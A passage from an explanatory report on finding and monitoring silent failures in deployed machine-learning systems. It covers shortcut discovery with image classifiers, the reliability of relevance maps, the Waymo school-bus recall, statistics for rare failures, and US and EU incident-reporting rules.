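4. Have one language model suggest an edit and another rewrite the description.
5. Repeat until the classifier chooses the class for ten images in a row, or for at most 1,000 rounds.

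Throughout the search, the method saves words that produce high probabilities. For one ImageNet classifier, the class "snorkel" responded to water, waves and sea animals as well as to snorkels. Each round takes about 15 seconds on two data-centre graphics processors, so a full search takes up to four hours per class.

The main test of whether the words reveal a shortcut used Waterbirds, an image dataset in which most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water. UNBOX produced "branch" for land birds and "water" for water birds. The researchers used these words to sort the training images by whether their backgrounds were typical, then trained a new classifier to do well on every group. Its accuracy on the worst group was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% for ordinary training and 89.9% for training with the true background labels.

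The 88.6% is thus the accuracy of a repaired classifier, and it shows that the words were nearly as useful as the true labels for this repair. It does not measure how often UNBOX finds a shortcut or how well it would detect failures in a live system. Waterbirds has one known shortcut that is easy to name, and the researchers specified birds as the subject of the search. The repair also used the original training images, which a customer who only rents a model would not have.

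A description that raises the probability is also weaker evidence than a clean edit, because the generator may add things nobody asked for, such as a duck in an image made from the word "water". The method works poorly for cues that are hard to put into words, such as fine textures, so it could easily miss the effects of an X-ray archive's image compression. Its descriptions are best treated as suggestions to test on real images.

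### How much failures reveal

A single failure can reveal a model's reliance on a cue that its average performance doesn't show. The Fisher vector classifier did reasonably well on boats, with an average precision of 70.9% across thousands of photographs. But when Lapuschkin and colleagues gave it a picture of a shipwreck on land, it classified the wreck as an aeroplane. Relevance maps showed that it relied on water at the bottom of a picture to recognise boats.

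But a shortcut that still works produces no failures. The speech model was right about nearly every silent recording, so there were hardly any errors to study. Clustering the maps of correct cases, testing at another hospital and editing inputs can all find such a shortcut before it fails. Looking at a few maps is less reliable. Delzer and Bender point out that a model may have sensible maps for images without the shortcut, so a team could examine many of them and wrongly conclude that the model is sound.

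Relevance maps and similar explanations can also be unfaithful, meaning that they misrepresent what the model uses. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among its inputs, by comparing its scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features directly. The correlation for how much each feature mattered was only 0.26 to 0.28, and SHAP did no better than chance at identifying whether a feature pushed the output up or down. These were internal features rather than pixels, so the figures may not carry over to X-rays.

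Researchers also disagree about how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. In one comparison of two methods in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026), one method scored better on two measures of quality, the other scored better on three, and there was no clear difference on four. On some of these measures, maps score higher if they highlight the object in the picture. Such measures are unsuitable when the aim is to find shortcuts, because an accurate map of the Fisher vector classifier would highlight the tag and score badly.

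Even a faithful heatmap cannot highlight a feature that isn't in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to rely on an artificial patch and often mistook sheep for cows when the patch was missing. A heatmap of such a mistake could not reveal the cause, so the researchers had to trace the error back to the training images.

One defence of relevance maps is that they only have to suggest a cue, which an edit can then test, as in the horse study. Achara and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped substantially when they masked the regions their method had marked as relevant to the task, so the maps were at least partly right. Explanations may also help with repairs, since Delzer and Bender found that repair methods based on explanations generally did better than others. However, the most consistent of these methods, counterfactual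 knowledge distillation, does not depend on relevance maps. It edits images until the model changes its answer, then has a person or a second model judge whether the right answer has also changed. Its results therefore support editing inputs more than trusting the maps.

A fault in the data can also look like a misreading. If a laboratory changes the unit of a blood test, a sepsis score may be wrong even though the model treats the number as it always has. The label used to check the model's answer may also be wrong. Zech and colleagues used software to extract diagnoses from Mount Sinai's written reports, and in a test it missed 7 of 41 reports of pneumonia and wrongly found pneumonia in 7 of 81 others. Some of the detector's apparent errors were therefore probably correct answers. In a system with several parts, the fault may also be in a part that runs after the perception model. If a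 robotaxi moves off beside a stopped school bus, it may have failed to recognise the bus, or recognised it and planned the wrong response.

A team should therefore check the labels and repair any known data faults before blaming a shortcut. If the errors disappear when the model runs again on the repaired inputs, the data caused them. If they remain, the team should run the editing test next.

### Turning a confirmed cue into a monitoring rule

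Once an edit has confirmed a cue, a monitor can repeat the same edit on live cases. For the pacemaker example, the rule could work as follows:

1. A small classifier checks whether a new X-ray shows a pacemaker.
2. If it does, software removes the device from a copy of the image.
3. The model scores both versions.
4. If the two scores fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold, the monitor sends the X-ray to a radiologist.

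If the threshold is 50%, an X-ray that scores 70% with the pacemaker and 35% without it would go to the radiologist, because removing the pacemaker changes the answer. One that scores 90% and 85% would pass, because the answer stays the same without it. Unlike a general check for unusual inputs, this rule gives the radiologist a specific reason for the alarm. For text, Ravuru and Srivastava's cues are already short programs, so a monitor could run them on every input.

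Some cues cannot be edited out, such as image processing that affects the whole X-ray. A hospital can instead run a second model, trained on data in which the cue does not help predict the diagnosis, and raise an alarm when the two models' outputs differ by more than a set amount. The version that Zech and colleagues trained with equal pneumonia rates at both hospitals could be the second model. Its AUROC was lower than the other versions' at those hospitals but about the same as theirs in Indiana.

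The team can also monitor the cue across many cases. Measuring the share of inputs that contain it requires no true labels, so a sudden rise in X-rays from an unfamiliar scanner could give an early warning. When labels arrive, the team can make the comparison that Ravuru and Srivastava use to screen cues. Among cases where the cue points to the wrong answer, they measure how often the model gives that answer, then compare that rate with the rate in similar cases without the cue. In the pacemaker example, the rates are 40% and 15%. If the gap widens, the shortcut is doing more harm.

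The rule will sometimes hold back correct answers, because people with pacemakers really are more likely to have enlarged hearts. As with the runway monitors, the team has to measure how many errors the rule catches for each correct output it rejects. The rule also applies only to the model the team tested it on. RoBERTa ignored three cues that BERT used, so after each retraining the team has to repeat the edits and drop the rule if the new model no longer responds to the cue.

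## Incident reports, repairs and legal duties

A company learns of some failures only because somebody outside it reports them. It then has to find the cause, repair the system and check that the repair works. This happened to Waymo, an Alphabet company whose driverless taxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in 2025 and 2026. A US school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign, called a stop arm, while children get on or off. In Texas, for example, other drivers must stop and remain stopped.

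### The Waymo school-bus case

In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car with no safety operator passing a school bus as children got off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), describes how the car came out of a side street and stopped, then drove round the front of the bus near the children and down its other side, past the stop arm. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports Waymo's explanation that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving and that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible. Waymo also said the car had kept a safe distance from the children.

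When NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October, its file listed one incident, from a news report. It still judged that there had very probably been others, based partly on what it had learned from Waymo and partly on the roughly two million miles Waymo's cars were driving each week. A pass becomes public only if somebody films it and shares the video. If that happened for one pass in 20, there would be about 20 passes for every video.

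More cases soon emerged in Austin, where the Atlanta incident prompted the school district, Austin ISD, to review footage from its buses' stop-arm cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. In a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road during school travel hours, and Waymo declined.

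By then, Waymo had already installed a repair. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), engineers identified the behaviour in October, a safety committee decided on 30 October to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November. On 24 November, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether a fix existed and whether Waymo would file a recall, which in the US is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo decided on 2 December to file one, and did so on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. The filing did not change how the cars drove, because every affected car already had the new software.

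According to the recall report, cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes moved off again before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm. Waymo linked this to a feature that keeps its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the system could classify it as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. The feature already existed, but the behaviour began with a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour and reported no collisions. Austin alone had counted 19 passes, so some may not have led to a citation or may have had another cause.

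The passes continued after the recall. *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, by the safety researcher Philip Koopman, quotes a school police official who put the Austin total at 24 in January. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It opened the query because most of the incidents it had counted came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the repair was complete (Reuters, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, Claims Journal, 2026). The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of those Waymo owns (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

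A recall query does not establish that the repair failed, and NHTSA had announced no outcome by early December 2026. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. It also quotes Waymo as saying that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March.

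### Who noticed first

Waymo's monitoring may have recorded the problem before anyone outside the company did. The recall report dates the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Waymo found it through "field monitoring", its checks on cars in service. NHTSA dates the Atlanta incident to the same day, and the recall report gives no location, so the two could be the same event. The report also doesn't state when Waymo's staff first recognised a pattern.

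The engineers found the cause while analysing a rise in the rate of passes, so Waymo was evidently counting them, which is the right way to monitor a failure that occurs in a small share of encounters. But they did this analysis in October, after the Atlanta video and in the month NHTSA began to investigate. Koopman, who has worked on the safety of automated vehicles for about 30 years, argues that Waymo should have known about the problem before Atlanta and acted only under public pressure. The dates are consistent with his view, but Waymo might still have found and fixed the fault without the video.

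Austin's assistant chief of school police told FOX 7 that none of the district's bus drivers had reported a Waymo car. The district learned of the passes from its cameras, and only after events in Atlanta gave it a reason to look.

Like a silent failure in a hospital score, a pass without a collision is easy to miss because it leaves few traces. No airbag goes off, nobody files an insurance claim, and the passenger arrives on time. By contrast, a crash on 23 January 2026, in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries, was reported quickly. Waymo told the regulator the same day and filed the legally required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026).

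To count passes, a company also needs a reliable record of what the bus was doing. If a car's software wrongly registers that a bus has switched off its lights, the car's log may record an illegal pass as a normal one. A person can introduce the same error. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. This account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents. If a log had used the assistant's answer as the true label, it would have recorded this pass as a correct decision. The bus's own cameras provided independent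 evidence.

### What Waymo's safety figures measure

Waymo bases its case for safety on crash data. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries (55 fewer) and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians (87 fewer) than an average human driver would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo adjusted the human figures for the kinds of roads its cars use and where in each city they drive. These large differences matter more for overall safety than the number of traffic tickets.

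But the 19 illegal passes of school buses in Austin would not change any of these figures, because none led to a crash. Koopman adds that Waymo drove most of its past miles with earlier software, so those miles are weaker evidence about the current version. The recall supports this point, since the behaviour appeared only after a software release changed a different function.

Koopman also compares Waymo with human drivers. About 98% of the drivers ticketed by Austin's stop-arm cameras in the first semester did not get a second ticket, while Waymo received many tickets. He estimates that about 1% of the area's human drivers passed a bus illegally, compared with 24 passes by a fleet of about 200 Waymo cars. The second comparison is unfair to Waymo, because a robotaxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car and meets more buses. Human drivers also break this law often. In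 the incident on 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus.

A fair comparison between Waymo and human drivers would use the number of passes per encounter with a stopped bus, so Waymo would need to publish exact counts of passes and encounters. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for the number of encounters for each vehicle and how Waymo had learned of each incident. The second answer could establish how much Waymo's own monitoring found.

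### Why the count after a repair can mislead

The five Austin passes after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which said updates were in place, are weak evidence about the repair because some of the cars may still have had the old software. Waymo did not finish installing the new version until 17 November, and the latest pass the district had recorded by 20 November was on the 14th. Passes after 17 November are better evidence that something was still wrong, and NHTSA has probably counted quite a few. If its count includes all 19 passes in the district's letter, at least 20 others must have come after the repair to form a majority.

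Even so, most of the incidents could come after a repair that greatly reduced the rate. Suppose Waymo's cars made 20 illegal passes in the eight weeks before the repair and 30 in the 30 school weeks after it. Then 60% of the passes would have come after the repair, even though the weekly rate fell from 2.5 to 1. If the growing fleet also met twice as many buses each week after the repair, the rate per encounter would have fallen by 80%. The count also depends on how people look for incidents. More districts may have begun to check their cameras after the news from Austin, which would raise the later count even if the cars drove no differently.

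The cause of each later incident also matters. A car may pass a school bus because a remote assistant gave the wrong answer, as on 12 January, even if the November software works as intended. A count that combines such cases with those in which the car moved off by itself can't show whether the repair removed the fault described in the recall report. It does show whether the whole service, including its human assistants, stops for school buses, which is what matters for the safety of children crossing the road.

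### The rule of three

Suppose the repaired cars meet n stopped buses and pass none of them illegally. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because a rare failure can fail to appear by chance. If the true rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. For a small p, that gives

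p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Encounters without a failure | The failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A fleet that met 3,000 stopped buses a week would need one week without a failure to show that its failure rate was below 1 in 1,000, and ten such weeks to show that it was below 1 in 10,000. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 with one failure and 6.3 with two, so one failure in 30,000 encounters would leave an upper limit of about 1.6 in 10,000.

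Small tests reveal little about rare failures. Waymo said, in a statement quoted by Koopman, that it had collected data with the Austin school district on various light patterns and conditions. If such a test included 100 encounters and the cars stopped every time, the true failure rate could still be almost 3%. The rate before the repair was probably already lower. Waymo's cars in Austin were known to pass about 1.5 stopped school buses a week, so a 3% rate would mean that the whole fleet of about 200 cars met only about 50 stopped buses a week. A joint session can still help engineers learn how the lights look in different conditions.

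The rule also applies to Waymo's crash figures. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in 21.1 million miles in Austin, so its rate there is probably below 3/21.1, or 0.14 per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 0.17. It also reports none in Atlanta, but over only 8.6 million miles, so the limit is 0.35, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22. The Atlanta record alone therefore does not show that the cars are safer than human drivers, although the figures for all cities combined do.

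Several conditions have to hold before anybody can apply the rule to a repair:

- The encounters must be independent. If the same cars meet the same bus at the same stop every morning, 3,000 encounters may provide far less information than 3,000 different ones.
- The software must stay the same. A clean record before an update is weaker evidence about the version after it.
- The encounters must include the situation that caused the failure. If a car judges that it is blocking a priority vehicle in only one encounter out of 50, then 3,000 encounters include about 60 such situations. Sixty clean ones limit the failure rate in that situation only to about 5%.
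- Somebody must notice every failure. If the monitoring catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

### Checking a repair in practice

A company can begin to check a repair before it has thousands of live encounters:

1. Replay the recordings of known failures with the new software and confirm that the car now waits.
2. Vary those recordings, for instance by moving the bus or adding traffic, and replay cases that the old software handled well, to make sure that the repair has not broken anything else.
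3. Install the new software on part of the fleet and compare failures per encounter between updated and older cars during the same weeks. This avoids mistaking a school holiday for an improvement.
4. Afterwards, keep counting encounters and failures separately for each software version, and check some of them against evidence from outside the car, such as stop-arm videos.

The recall report gives no test results, but it mentions "successful validation" before the release and an incremental rollout. Hospitals can use the same approach. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, recommends testing each new version of a medical AI model on a fixed dataset and updating that dataset when necessary.

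The company also has to decide what to do until it has enough evidence. Koopman proposes that Waymo treat stopped school buses as outside its operational design domain. The cars would avoid bus routes at school times and stop safely if they met a loading bus. Waymo had rejected a broader pause when it announced the recall, saying it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A pause could also lead to more crashes if passengers switch to human-driven cars that crash more often. But a restriction around buses during school hours would affect only a small part of the service, so Koopman's narrower proposal seems reasonable while the failure rate remains uncertain. NIST found that there is generally no agreed threshold for intervening, and one would have been useful here.

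In a later case, Waymo did temporarily limit where its cars could drive, and it recalled nearly 3,900 of them in June 2026 after incidents in Arizona and California, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

### US crash reports

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies that operate automated vehicles to report every crash in which somebody alleges an injury or an airbag deploys, and some crashes with only minor damage. The order's third amendment took effect after 16 June 2025, according to Waymo (2025). NHTSA publishes the crash data, so researchers can use them to compare crash rates, as Waymo does.

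Under the order, a company would not have to report a car that passes a school bus without touching anything. NHTSA's letter to Waymo separately requests video of incidents that were reportable under the order and of incidents that were not. To learn about incidents that were not reportable, NHTSA has to know enough to ask. It can then demand documents, videos and counts, with penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to answer fully. The public may see only part of the answer, as with the confidential totals in the recall query.

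Crash reports also depend on the company's honesty. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, then owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over as a fallback, which made the harm worse by dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

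### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets monitoring duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many medical devices and some emergency triage software. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it. For a sepsis score, the software company would be the provider and the hospital would be the deployer.

| Article | Duty | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
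|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers must build systems that automatically log events throughout their lifetime | What the system did before a failure | Inputs or actions that the log omits |
| 26 | Deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, keep its logs for at least six months and report risks and serious incidents | Failures that staff can see in daily use | Failures that the instructions do not tell staff to look for |
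| 72 | Providers must collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime, following a written plan | A decline across many hospitals | Anything that the plan does not measure |
| 73 | Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days and within 10 if somebody has died | Serious harm with a likely link to the system | Near misses, and harm that nobody connects with the system |

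The six-month minimum for logs would have prevented the loss of data in the FAMOS trial, whose platform deleted its records after 30 days. Article 72 is the most useful of the four for detecting silent failures, because it requires providers to look for problems without waiting for an accident. Its usefulness will depend on each provider's monitoring plan, since a plan that tracked only crashes and response times would miss a fall in calibration.

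The duty to report incidents is narrower. It covers only serious incidents, which are those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. For medical devices, Article 73 applies only to breaches of fundamental rights, because the EU's medical device rules already cover harm to patients. Those rules also require manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefits and risks. These reports could reveal a gradual decline if hospitals recognise and report the individual errors.

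Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. An old hospital score that nobody updates could therefore remain exempt, even though unmaintained models like those Kopanitsa studied may need monitoring most.

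The four articles also do not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which the EU regulates under separate laws. If a robotaxi passed a school bus in Europe, the incident would have to be discovered through vehicle rules, the police or a bystander.

### The US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. Manufacturers must normally tell the FDA within 30 days if they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to malfunctions that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if they happened again, so this duty covers some near misses that US crash reporting would leave out. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices, but reporting malfunctions is optional for them.

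Incident reports work best for sudden, visible faults, such as software assigning one patient's scan to another, and poorly for risk scores. If a sepsis model gives a low score to a patient who later dies, staff may reasonably blame the infection, and a single low score is not clearly a malfunction in a model known to miss some cases. The rules also exclude some clinical decision support software if doctors can review the basis for its recommendations themselves.

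For routine monitoring, the FDA relies more on guidance and on conditions for individual devices. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that manufacturers plan how they will monitor an AI device's performance after release, but FDA guidance is not binding. Manufacturers can also ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates to a model and how they will test each one. If the FDA agrees, they can make those updates without a new application. Such a plan could require each update to reach a minimum accuracy on a fixed test set for each important group of patients before it goes live, but that alone would not show whether the updated model still works a year later.
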